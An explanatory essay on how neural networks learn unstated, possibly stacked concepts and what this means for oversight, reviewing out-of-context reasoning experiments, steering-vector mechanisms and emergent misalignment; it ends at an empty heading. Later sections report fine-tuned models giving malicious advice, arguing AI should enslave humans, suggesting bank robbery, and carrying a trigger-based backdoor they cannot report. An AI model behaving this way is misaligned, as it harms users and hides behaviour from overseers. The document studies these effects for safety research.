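# Stacked implicit concepts in neural networks: how learned representations build on one another, and what this means for oversight

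## The claim and the terms it needs

A stacked implicit concept is a concept that a neural network has learned although no training document states it, and that the network computes from at least one other unstated concept. The idea comes from AI safety research. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read, and people who want to know what a model has learned, or to keep it from learning something, usually start with that text. If a model can infer things the text never states, and then infer more from those, reading or censoring the text gives people less and less control over what the model learns.

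### Layers, weights and gradient descent

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. A photograph or a sentence goes in as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies those numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and so produces a new list. The next layer does the same to that list, and so on until the output. After the adding-up comes a simple bend, the activation function. One common choice replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* explains why plain sums would be useless on their own: one linear function applied to another is still linear, so a hundred such layers would do no more than one. (Double a number, then triple it, and all you have done is multiply by six.)

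A nonlinearity between layers lets a later layer build on what an earlier one has computed. For example, a network might need to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1, where each input is either 0 or 1. No weighted sum of a and b can do this. But one layer can compute max(0, a + b), which counts the inputs that are 1, and max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both are. The next layer can then subtract twice the second number from the first, which gives the right output in all four cases. The network therefore represents whether both inputs are 1 as an intermediate step, even though that isn't part of the task's description.

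In that example a person picked the weights. In practice nobody does. The weights start out random, and the developer supplies examples and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the output is. A procedure called back-propagation works backwards from the error, layer by layer, and calculates for each weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Those slopes together are the gradient. Gradient descent then moves every weight a short way downhill:

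new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

Suppose the whole network is one weight, currently 1, and the input 2 should give the output 6. The network outputs 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight moves to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. The next step brings the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Training a large model adjusts billions of weights at once in this way, using a small random batch of examples at each step, which is why the method is called "stochastic gradient descent" (SGD). Each step makes the weights slightly less wrong on the current examples, and whatever structure the finished network has accumulates from a great many such steps, without a plan. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, says that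 people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

A language model's basic task is to predict the next piece of a text. Developers begin with pre-training, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and trains the same model further on a smaller, more specific dataset (the report's example is a corpus of radiological images). Each training step uses the same arithmetic as before, but the weights start from where pre-training left them, so fine-tuning adjusts a network that already encodes a great deal about the world. Experimenters also like fine-tuning because a researcher who writes the dataset knows exactly what it states and what it leaves out, while nobody can check everything in a pre-training corpus.

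### Representations, features and latents

As an input passes through a neural network, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activity. A representation is a pattern of activity that encodes something about the input. Barez and colleagues trace the study of these patterns back to Geoffrey Hinton, who showed in 1986 that networks can learn representations spread over many units. They also describe Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 finding that early layers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, detected edges, while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. Soon afterwards, other researchers examined language networks neuron by neuron and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation, though nobody had labelled these for the network. It is therefore already known that networks form concepts unprompted and that deep layers build on what shallow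 layers provide. However, the concepts these early studies reported were ones a person could recognise.

A feature is a property of the input that the network computes internally. Researchers often model it as a direction. If a layer holds a thousand numbers, its activity is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and the further the point lies along the feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is present. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites the standard example, from a 2013 language network, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

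Even specialists use the word "feature" for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it used for directions, for parts of a circuit (a set of connected parts that carry out one computation), and for entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activity as a sum of a few learned items. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) takes features to be the basic units of representation, which cannot be split into simpler ones. This definition still allows stacking, because a feature can be a single direction in the layer where it appears and also be computed from several features in earlier layers.

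A latent is a variable that affects the data but does not appear in it. A shop's records might list sales of ice cream and umbrellas and never mention the weather, yet the weather affects both. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* formalises this as x = g(z), where the function g turns latent factors z into the observations x. The learner sees only x. A latent is part of the process that produced the data, so it is distinct from a representation, which is part of the network. When training goes well, the network acquires a representation that varies with the latent and uses it to predict. If no document mentions the latent, that representation is an implicit concept.

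### The claim of June 2024

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, June 2024) reported that language models could infer latent information from evidence scattered over many training documents. Treutlein and colleagues worried that a developer might delete every explicit statement of a hazardous fact, such as how to make a pathogen, but leave enough hints for the model to recover it. In one test, a model trained only on distances between an unidentified city and known ones could say that the city was Paris. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a primer by one of the paper's authors, classes this as out-of-context reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning without that reasoning appearing in the text in front of it. Evans suggests that some of this reasoning may take place during training, while the model learns to compress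 the data.

The stacking claim appeared in the comments on a summary that the team posted online on 21 June 2024. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had commented that the results were unsurprising because, in his view, fine-tuning had only attached a new label to a concept the model already had. The next commenter, Thane Ruthenis, agreed that a new pattern is unexciting if it simply combines two patterns from the training data (the comment is also in the forum's collection *All of Thane Ruthenis's Comments + Replies*). But he argued that once gradient descent has written that pattern into the network, it can add another that builds on the first, and so on. The result would be "a tall tower of implicit patterns building on implicit patterns", which could be arbitrarily sophisticated and strange. People would not know what these patterns were or how to elicit them, so they could neither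 judge whether the patterns were safe nor train them out.

That is four claims in a row, and each needs its own evidence:

1. A network learns one implicit concept.
2. That concept becomes a part of the next one.
3. This repeats until the network relies on concepts that lie far from anything in the data.
4. People then cannot assess, elicit or remove those concepts, because they cannot name them.

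Ruthenis argued for this but offered no experiment. He wrote that learned implicit concepts "almost definitely can" build on each other, and that everyone already knew it was happening. The paper by Treutlein and colleagues supports the opening claim but barely addresses the rest. They worked with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now several generations old, on deliberately simple problems. They called the results brittle and thought such models were unlikely to be able to do this yet in ways that mattered for safety, though they expected the ability to improve with scale.

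It is plausible on general grounds that one implicit concept can build on another. Gradient descent works with whatever activity the network already has, and it doesn't distinguish an implicit concept from one that a document spells out. If a layer contains a quantity that helps lower the loss, the weights that read it will grow. How far this stacking goes is much harder to work out by reasoning alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists as an open problem the need for a clearer theory of how small circuits combine into abilities such as abstraction and planning, and without such a theory nobody can calculate how many levels of concepts to expect.

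Ruthenis once tried to describe what a strange result might look like, in a separate exchange about whether models might come to reason in a code that people cannot read. He guessed, in what he called "spitballing", that it might be some combination of familiar encodings that is trivial for the model but opaque to people, because they have no theory of the space in which it is trivial. Fabien Roger, the researcher on the other side, had run experiments that gave some evidence that models handle codes poorly if those codes were absent from pre-training. Roger said he would change his mind a fair amount if someone showed him a code that models pick up easily by themselves and that pre-training hardly contains. Ruthenis's guess is not such an example. Codes for reasoning also differ from concepts in general, so the exchange does not settle the larger question.

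The last claim in the list depends less on the others than it appears to. In mathematics, each concept is defined from earlier ones, and people can inspect all of it because they named the concepts as they went. A network might likewise stack many levels of concepts and remain open to inspection, provided that someone could name each level. Even without stacking, a single concept that nobody can name or detect would be a problem for oversight. Stacking gives us a reason to expect many such concepts, and to expect them to be harder to recognise at higher levels.

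Being able to assess, elicit or remove a concept also doesn't guarantee being able to do the other two. Ruthenis links removal to elicitation because of how training adjusts weights. The slope for a weight is proportional to the activity that passes through it, so if a concept is inactive on every example in the corrective training, the weights applied to it get no correction. This is a real difficulty, but removal requires examples that activate the concept, and someone might happen to find those without knowing what the concept is. The case that prompted the discussion also suggests that elicitation is often possible, at least for ground-level concepts, because the models could often put the learned concept into words, as Ruthenis himself noted with some surprise.

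### Is the vibe of Victorian poetry in the data?

Byrnes's reply challenged the part of the claim that makes it sound alarming, that none of these patterns are present in the training data. He wrote that everyone knows training finds underlying patterns that help to predict the text, such as "the vibe of Victorian poetry", and that he would have said this vibe is present in the training data. If he is right, the tower consists of ordinary learning, and the claim describes in frightening terms what every language model does.

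He is right about one meaning of "present", but a concept can be absent from the data in three senses. It can be *unstated*, meaning that the data imply it but it is never written down. For example, a table of distances can imply "this city is Paris" without stating it. It can be *unnamed*, meaning that human language has no word or short description for it. This may be true of some chess concepts that researchers have extracted from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. Or the data may *not imply it at all*, in which case it is a by-product of how the network learns. For example, one network may develop a feature because of its random starting weights, while a second network trained on the same data from different starting weights never does.

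The poems imply the vibe of Victorian poetry, and Byrnes's phrase gives it a name of sorts. A model can pick it up even if no document sets it out in full. It is therefore absent in the first sense at most. The same is true of most of what a tower would contain if gradient descent built each level because it helped with prediction, since a level that helps predict the data reflects some regularity in the data. Byrnes has the stronger argument on this point, and "none of which are present" should read "none of which are stated".

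Another of his examples, "Gandalf as a Martian pirate", falls outside the scheme because the user's request supplies the combination. He correctly noted that models can handle such concepts even when they occur nowhere in the training data. But the weights don't need to represent that combination beforehand, so the example is weak evidence about what models learn in training.

The boundary between what data imply and what the learner adds is also less sharp than the three senses suggest. The pairs (200, 24) and (300, 124) fit the rule "subtract 176", but they also fit infinitely many other rules. A network that learns subtraction from them does so partly because of its own biases towards some rules over others. Comparing networks with different starting weights helps separate the two influences, because a concept that appears in all of them probably depends more on the data than one that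 appears only once. This test is imperfect because networks of the same design share many biases.

The worry about oversight still remains, because it depends much more on whether people can name and find a concept than on whether the data imply it. The axioms of geometry imply every theorem in a geometry textbook, but someone who had read only the axioms would not know what the theorems were.

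## How a model learns a concept that no training document states

The stacking claim begins with a network that learns one implicit concept. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability they tested inductive out-of-context reasoning, where "inductive" means that the model has to combine many observations to learn a fact that is never stated in its training data. Evans also counts simpler cases as out-of-context reasoning, such as a model that answers, without writing out any steps, who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model presumably joins two facts stated outright in its training data, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won the prize that year.

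### A latent, its documents and its questions

The formal definition starts from a latent z, which takes one of a set Z of possible values. For example, Z might be the cities of the world, and z might be Paris. A function φ_T generates training documents that depend on z:

d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)

The sign ~ means that the function draws the documents at random, so one value of z can produce many different documents. After fine-tuning on them, the model has to answer questions that a different function generates from the same z:

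Q ~ φ_E(z)

The questions must differ in form from the training documents and require knowledge or skills from pre-training, and the prompt must not contain any of those documents.

It matters most that the test differs in form from the training documents. Suppose the documents give distances from a French city that they don't name. If the test asks for more distances, a model could pass with a formula that only fits distances. That formula wouldn't help it answer a question about what people eat in the city. For that, the model needs something that connects the distances with what it already knows about France.

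### Five hidden cities

In the Locations experiment, the team gave the centres of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos random five-digit codes, such as City 50337 for Paris. Each training document gave the distance or compass direction between two places, nearly always a coded city and a known one. One document put City 50337 at 11,800 km from Santiago, and another put it north of Kinshasa. The team left out every known city within 2,000 km of a coded one, because a model could guess Paris too easily from a short distance to a neighbour. They shifted each distance by a random amount of up to 200 km and rounded it to the nearest 100 km, so that the model could not match a figure memorised in pre-training.

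No single document contains enough information to determine the location. A distance of 11,800 km from Santiago fits every point on a circle. A distance from Sydney gives a second circle, which crosses the first at only two points. A further measurement picks one of those points, and if the data is noisy, it takes several more to be confident. The model never sees these measurements together in a prompt, so training has to accumulate the evidence in the weights from one document to the next.

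The training set held 5,045 documents for each coded city, or 25,225 in all. For each coded city, 5,000 documents covered 500 known cities, with two types of question and five wordings of each. The other 45 compared the coded cities with each other and with themselves. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in ten separate runs, each making one pass through a training set with new codes, wordings and orderings.

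The models' distance estimates were off by an average of 283 km for known cities that were at least 2,000 km away and not in the training set. They did worse on nearer cities, probably because they had trouble producing a distance shorter than any in their training data. When asked a different form of question, which city a code stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time without being given options.

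The team asked which country City 50337 is in and offered five options: France, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Germany and the United Kingdom. They left out Belgium, which lies between these countries, because even a model without fine-tuning tends to pick the country in the middle of a group. The fine-tuned models consistently beat GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning on such questions, and they could also pick the right city from a list of cities in the same country. When asked about typical foods, with four wrong options from neighbouring countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for blind guessing. That question needs an extra step, since the model has to get from the code to France and then from France to boeuf bourguignon.

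Two parts of the design made the task easier than it sounds. Every prompt opened by telling the model that a GPS company had assigned codes to cities around the world and that the model had access to their real names, so the model only had to work out which city each code stood for. The cities were also famous. When the team used Ankara instead, the fine-tuned models identified it as Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to other cities in Turkey. The models could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

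### Functions, coins, parities and mixtures

The other four tasks use arithmetic, chance and logic instead of geography. For Functions, the team chose 19 simple functions, such as x + 14, x mod 2, and x divided by 3 and rounded down, and gave each a random six-letter name. About half of the 96,000 training documents were a few lines of Python code that applied one function to one whole number between −99 and 98, followed by the result. The rest combined functions, which is relevant to whether models can build on what they have learned. After training, GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions, though it struggled with those that multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, although its training examples only went from input to output.

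The results varied between functions, and the variation was not fully explained. The models defined x − 1 correctly around 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so they seem to have learned that the function adds a small number without being able to state the number. The team's possible explanations included noise and the random names. Some names that began with "py" led the model to answer with what looked like a Python memory address. In a separate run, the models could define functions such as x + 883, so unusual numbers were not the obstacle.

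Coins tests whether a model can pool noisy evidence. Each document reported a single flip of a coin with a neutral name, such as KLS. Half of the models trained on biased coins that landed on their favoured side 70% of the time, and the other half on coins that did so 80% of the time. According to the team, nobody can tell these apart with 90% confidence from fewer than 122 flips. A rough calculation gives a similar number. After n flips, the share landing on the favoured side typically differs from its true value by about 0.43/√n. If the cut-off is 0.75, which is 0.05 from either true value, an error rate of 10% requires that gap to be about 1.28 times the typical deviation, so n ≈ 121.

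When the team asked the models whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, all of them leaned towards 0.8. But the models trained on the 0.8 coin leaned further, enough for the team to correctly identify which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had been trained on. The models had therefore absorbed a difference that only shows up over more than a hundred documents, even though their individual answers were poor. They also exaggerated the bias, predicting heads more than 90% of the time after training on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time.

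Parity Learning uses eight variables, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0, and each document reports whether the sum of several of them is odd or even. Most of these sums don't determine any variable on their own. For example, if A + B is odd, B + C is odd and A + B + C is even, then A and C must be 1 and B must be 0, but no two of those facts are enough to fix all three values. GPT-3.5 gave the correct value of a variable an average probability of 80% and could use the values in new settings, for instance to decide which of two words a program should print. Two sizes of Llama 3, a model whose weights anyone can download, also scored above baseline on this task.

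All of these tasks attach the latent to a name, which gives the model somewhere to store what it learns and signals that there is something to learn. The Mixture of Functions task gives the functions no name. It uses two functions chosen from a set of five, and each training document shows three input-output pairs from one of the two, with no hint that there are two. GPT-3.5 learned to predict these pairs almost perfectly. When it had to select, from a list of all five, exactly the functions that could have produced the data, it did badly in absolute terms but better than the baseline. It also beat the baseline at identifying how many functions there were.

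### Guesses, memories and newer models

A model that knows nothing about a function might still answer "x + 14" now and then and sometimes be right by luck. To measure that luck, the team kept the target answer fixed and shuffled the names. If one function was x + 14, they asked about the other functions and counted how often the model still answered x + 14. A model that always gave one of the 19 valid definitions, without knowing which function each one belonged to, would give the target answer 1 time in 19 on average. A model that has learned the concept must give the target answer more often for the right name than for the wrong ones, and this happened in all five tasks. For multiple-choice questions about cities, the team used the untrained model as the baseline instead.

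Another possibility is that the fine-tuned model merely memorises training examples and infers the latent from them only when asked. To test this, the team put up to 200 training documents in the prompt of GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning and asked it the same questions, without letting it write out its reasoning. It did no better than the baseline on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. On the two function tasks it beat the baseline but did worse overall than the fine-tuned models. If a model cannot infer the answer from 200 examples in its prompt, it probably can't do so from examples it has only partly memorised, so most of the inference must have happened during training.

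This comparison somewhat favors fine-tuning, which used far more examples, up to 32,000 for a single question. The team also chose the tasks to show what fine-tuning can do and didn't try to improve the prompts. However, increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little difference, so the number of examples doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave both models. On Coins, Parity Learning and Mixture of Functions, it was no better at predicting new examples of the training task, so its gain there was in using the latent. But the team warned against inferring a trend from two models whose design and training they could not inspect.

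Those results are from 2024, and later work has used somewhat newer models. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, studied a related ability in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They trained the models on descriptions of made-up chatbots, including one called Pangolin that always answers in German, but not on any dialogue with them. Then they filled a prompt with German answers, as if the model had given them, and asked the model its name. GPT-4o could infer that it was Pangolin. It mostly failed with a chatbot that gives wrong yes-or-no answers and with one called Axolotl that favours words beginning with vowels. Examples of Axolotl's style even made it less likely to give that name. The training documents state the chatbots' habits, so this task involves less hidden inference than Locations, but GPT-4o was still unreliable.

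GPT-4o and Gemma 3, the model used in the main follow-up to the 2024 experiments, are both much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. Current models can probably infer more than these results show, but the results can't be used to estimate how much more.

### A new trigger for an old concept

Byrnes, who had called the 2024 results unsurprising, proposed a mechanism for them. Suppose the hidden function is x − 176. An ordinary model can give sensible answers about x − 176, so it must already have some way to represent that function. When the fine-tuned model processes f(…), its early layers register the name, somewhat later layers enter a state that represents "x − 176", and the rest of the network uses that state to compute inferences and produce words. Byrnes claims that fine-tuning adds only the connection from the name to the state, and that everything after it was already in place.

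Gradient descent could build that connection through many small updates. At first, the name f activates every such representation by a small random amount. If activating "x − 176" slightly more would improve the prediction for the current example, the update slightly strengthens the link from f to that representation. Links from f to other representations help on some examples and hurt on others, so they don't grow as steadily. After thousands of updates, f reliably activates the right representation.

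Byrnes's account also explains how a model trained only to predict a function's outputs could write down its definition, which had surprised Ruthenis. On this account, pre-training had already built the path from the representation to the words, because that path is useful for predicting computer code and mathematics homework. The mix-up between Ankara and Istanbul is consistent with this too, because a link to a strong existing representation of Istanbul fits the distances fairly well and is presumably easier to form.

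But the account explains the successes better than the failures. In Mixture of Functions, the models predicted the pairs almost perfectly but were poor at identifying the functions behind them. If fine-tuning had activated the model's general representations of those functions, identifying them should have been easy. Fine-tuning must sometimes produce a narrower solution that works for the training task but isn't connected to the rest of the model's knowledge.

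It is also unclear what counts as a concept that "already existed". Byrnes didn't think it mattered whether the model had ever seen x − 176 in training. This seems right, since a model can presumably assemble that function from subtraction and a number. But then the phrase covers anything that someone could describe to the model in a prompt, such as the fact that City 50337 is Paris. A learned concept would be new in a stronger sense if the original model could not use it even after a full description. None of the five tasks involves a concept like that.

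### A single added vector

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines what fine-tuning changes inside a model. The experiments use Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, on the Locations and Functions tasks and on two tasks from later work on risk-taking. In one of the risk tasks, a model learns to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option, though neither is labelled as such. The test is whether it then correctly describes itself as risk-seeking or cautious.

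They fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter (LoRA). This method freezes the original weight matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, which are the only parts that training adjusts. For incoming activity h, the output changes from Wh to

Wh + BAh

Wang and colleagues put an adapter on a single layer and found that fine-tuning had taught it to add vectors along one direction, more or less regardless of the text, even though the added part BAh could be different for every input. They recorded BAh at 40 tokens (the words or word-pieces that a language model processes), half from a training example and half from a passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of an enemy fleet, which was unrelated to any of the tasks. They then compared every pair of these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.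 Nearly all the values were close to 1 or −1.

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activity to push it towards a concept. If an adapter works roughly like a steering vector, a steering vector should be able to replace it. Wang and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they extracted the common direction from the adapter and added it by itself, which produced some of the same generalization, though less of it and less consistently. Second, they started from a random vector and trained only that vector by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights unchanged. For cities and functions, they added it only at the tokens of the code name. These trained vectors did as well as the adapters or better on the test questions for cities, functions and risk-taking.

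This is strong evidence for Byrnes's account. A steering vector is a list of a few thousand numbers, too small to store the geography and cooking of Japan. If adding one at "City 12345" lets the model answer varied questions about Tokyo, that knowledge must come from weights that the training didn't change. Wang and colleagues draw the same conclusion, though as a hypothesis they call fuzzy. They suggest that the base model already represents the concept, that circuits for many other tasks already use that representation, and that both kinds of training end up activating it.

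*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) tested both findings on further cases in which a fine-tuned model describes its own learned behaviour. In every case, a vector extracted from the adapter captured the target behaviour, and so did a vector trained directly.

### Where the simple picture strains

If fine-tuning makes "City 12345" activate the concept of London, a natural guess for the learned vector is the model's average activity over many uses of the word "London" minus its activity at "City 12345". Wang and colleagues computed vectors this way and found that adding them in early layers worked well on the test questions. But the vectors that training produced pointed in very different directions from these. In the Functions task, five training runs with different random starts also produced vectors with little resemblance to each other.

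One possible reason is that later layers use only some aspects of the activity they receive. Two vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions can agree on those aspects and differ everywhere else, so their cosine similarity would be low even though they have the same effect. This explanation would be compatible with Byrnes. The trained vectors may also reach the right answers by a different route from the one "London" normally takes. We can't tell from the similarity scores which explanation is right. Both are a problem for anyone who hopes to recognise a learned concept by its direction, because the direction might be different in the next training run.

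Trying to read the vectors also gave mixed results. The logit lens, a common technique, applies the model's final step directly to a vector and lists the tokens the model would favour. For the vector that made the model cautious, the top ten included "cautious" and words for lowering or reducing in several languages, along with "clarinet". For the Tokyo vector, the list included "teger", "URI" and "engender" but nothing that suggested Tokyo, even though Tokyo is a very familiar concept.

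Some training setups failed outright. With adapters on every layer instead of one, Gemma 3 showed practically no out-of-context reasoning on cities and functions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single-layer adapter works better because it avoids overfitting, which means fitting the particular training examples too closely. More freedom to change the network therefore doesn't always help a model learn the general concept, and the model can end up learning something narrower.

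In the remaining task, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, a behaviour known as a backdoor. Both adapters and steering vectors made this work almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Surprisingly, a vector that was always present could make behaviour depend on the trigger, apparently by changing what the last token attended to earlier in the prompt. But the models could not report that they had a backdoor, and they did worse on those questions than the original Gemma. This is another case of a model learning to act on a hidden rule that it cannot report. The adapters failed too, so the result is not evidence of a limit specific to steering vectors.

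### Reasoning training and the base model

The tasks so far are small and artificial. A larger test of Byrnes's idea comes from reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of steps before they answer. These models do much better on mathematics than the base models they start from, which have had only pre-training, and researchers have asked how much of this ability was already present in the base models.

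Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a model stops partway through a solution and tries something else, often with the word "Wait". The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, does not backtrack. The researchers ran a reasoning model's written solutions through it, recorded its activity shortly before each point where the reasoning model had backtracked, and subtracted the average activity to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, about as effectively as a vector taken from the reasoning model itself, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

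Fine-tuning gave this old representation a new effect, whereas in the f(x) case Byrnes described, it gave an old representation a new trigger. Here, training had therefore built something further on top of the old representation. Ward and colleagues are cautious about generalizing. They studied a single reasoning model, and the direction is active in many places where no backtracking follows. They think it is one of several signals that work together.

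Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models out of their base models. For each pair, they sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and trained a steering vector to induce each kind in the base model. The base model then wrote the solution, and whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add. They measured how much of the gap between the two models' scores this hybrid closed. If the base model scores 40, the reasoning model 80 and the hybrid 70, the hybrid has closed 75% of the gap.

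The answer depended on how the reasoning model had been trained. Four of the models were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. For these, the hybrid recovered roughly 76% of the gap on average, while adding vectors at only 5 to 12% of tokens. Four others were trained by distillation, which means fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model, and for these the hybrid recovered 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas distillation teaches it new ones.

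Both findings need some caution. The hybrid needs the reasoning model running beside it to choose when to steer, and much of the skill may lie in that timing. A low score shows only that a handful of vectors could not reproduce the change, and for distilled models the share recovered rose with size, to between 15 and 20% for the two largest. Still, Ward's result fits well with this one. The reasoning model in that experiment was also distilled, and no steering vector could make the base model do what the reasoning model did.

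*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) provides another kind of evidence for the conclusion about reinforcement learning. The team used reinforcement learning to train only steering vectors in a base model, and these produced much of the improvement that full fine-tuning brings. Some of the effect was surprisingly shallow. The last layer's vector acted mostly on the first token of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely.

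### What is left of the first step

The 2024 experiments show that a model can learn and use a fact that no training document states, and nothing in Byrnes's account or the steering-vector results contradicts this. "City 50337 is Paris" therefore meets the definition of an implicit concept. However, the network mostly gained a pointer to a concept that it already had and that people have a name for. A stack of concepts made only of such pointers would contain nothing stranger than the base model does.

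Byrnes's account can't hold for all of training, though. A network with random weights has no representation of Paris or subtraction to point to, so pre-training must form its concepts in some other way. Those two concepts hardly count as implicit, since the pre-training text discusses both at length, but pre-training also produces features that no document states. Fine-tuning experiments start from a pre-trained model and are not designed to observe how those features form. The poor recovery for distilled models suggests that later training can sometimes create new mechanisms as well, although Venhoff and colleagues did not identify them.

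Pointers alone can cause trouble for a developer who censors training data, because a hazardous fact may be just an unstated connection between things the developer has good reason to teach the model. Pointers should still be easier to oversee than new concepts, since a person could recognise what they point to, although the Tokyo vector suggests that even recognising it can take work.

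## Personas and triggers inferred from narrow training data

Most of the inferred concepts discussed so far were facts, such as which city a code name stands for. A model can also infer what character it should have, or when it should change its behaviour. An inferred character matters more for safety than an inferred fact like the city, because it affects answers on every subject, including those absent from the training data.

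### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user about them. Afterwards, in conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and argued that AI should enslave humans, although the training examples included no such conversations.

The most informative control kept the insecure code but gave a harmless reason for it, such as a lesson on computer security. That prevented the broad misalignment. Insecure code by itself is therefore not enough to cause the effect, and it seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever is writing it. (Developers have since turned this into a training method called inoculation prompting.)

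Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using the same 6,000 requests for Python code. When they trained GPT-4o on correct answers to those requests instead, it stayed aligned. Training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also caused misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

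How often this happens depends on the model and the data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful advice in three subjects. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another language model grade the answers. These are the shares of answers that were coherent but misaligned:

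| Model | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

Models trained on good advice in the same subjects gave at most one misaligned answer in 240. The difference is clear, but the exact percentages are less meaningful than they seem. Vetter and colleagues note that critics have called this test unrealistic and sensitive to its cut-offs. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model on bad advice from the OpenAI experiments, used a different grader, and found almost no misalignment.

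### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activity over pre-training text. They then compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning, on prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and picked 1,000 candidates from those that had become more active. They added each candidate to the original model as a steering vector and identified the ten with the most control over misalignment.

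They named the strongest of the ten features "toxic persona". In pre-training text, it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. In chats, it is active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model past its safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

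The toxic persona feature also became substantially more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The team's explanation is that a model learns many personas in pre-training, including nasty ones. Training on insecure code strengthens a nasty persona because that persona makes bad code more likely, which lowers the loss. The persona's other habits come with it, so the model becomes nasty in general. Some evidence comes from reasoning models that the team rewarded for wrong answers. These models became misaligned too, and some wrote in their reasoning about taking on a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so broad misalignment must be easy to learn, which suggests that the model already represents it.

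Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four open models. The strongest was in Gemma 3 27B. Adding it to a model trained on good advice raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with the 35% that fine-tuning had produced. Adding random features from the same pool had almost no effect.

They also searched a million web pages for text that activates these features, and found villains, domination and dark role-play. Surprisingly, fine-tuning on those pages didn't make the models coherently misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same pages did, at rates of up to 10%. They suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning "binds" a persona from pre-training to the assistant's role, and that the synthetic pairs work as an efficient pointer to that persona. Byrnes explains the hidden function in the same way, with x −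 176 in place of the persona.

### Old bird names

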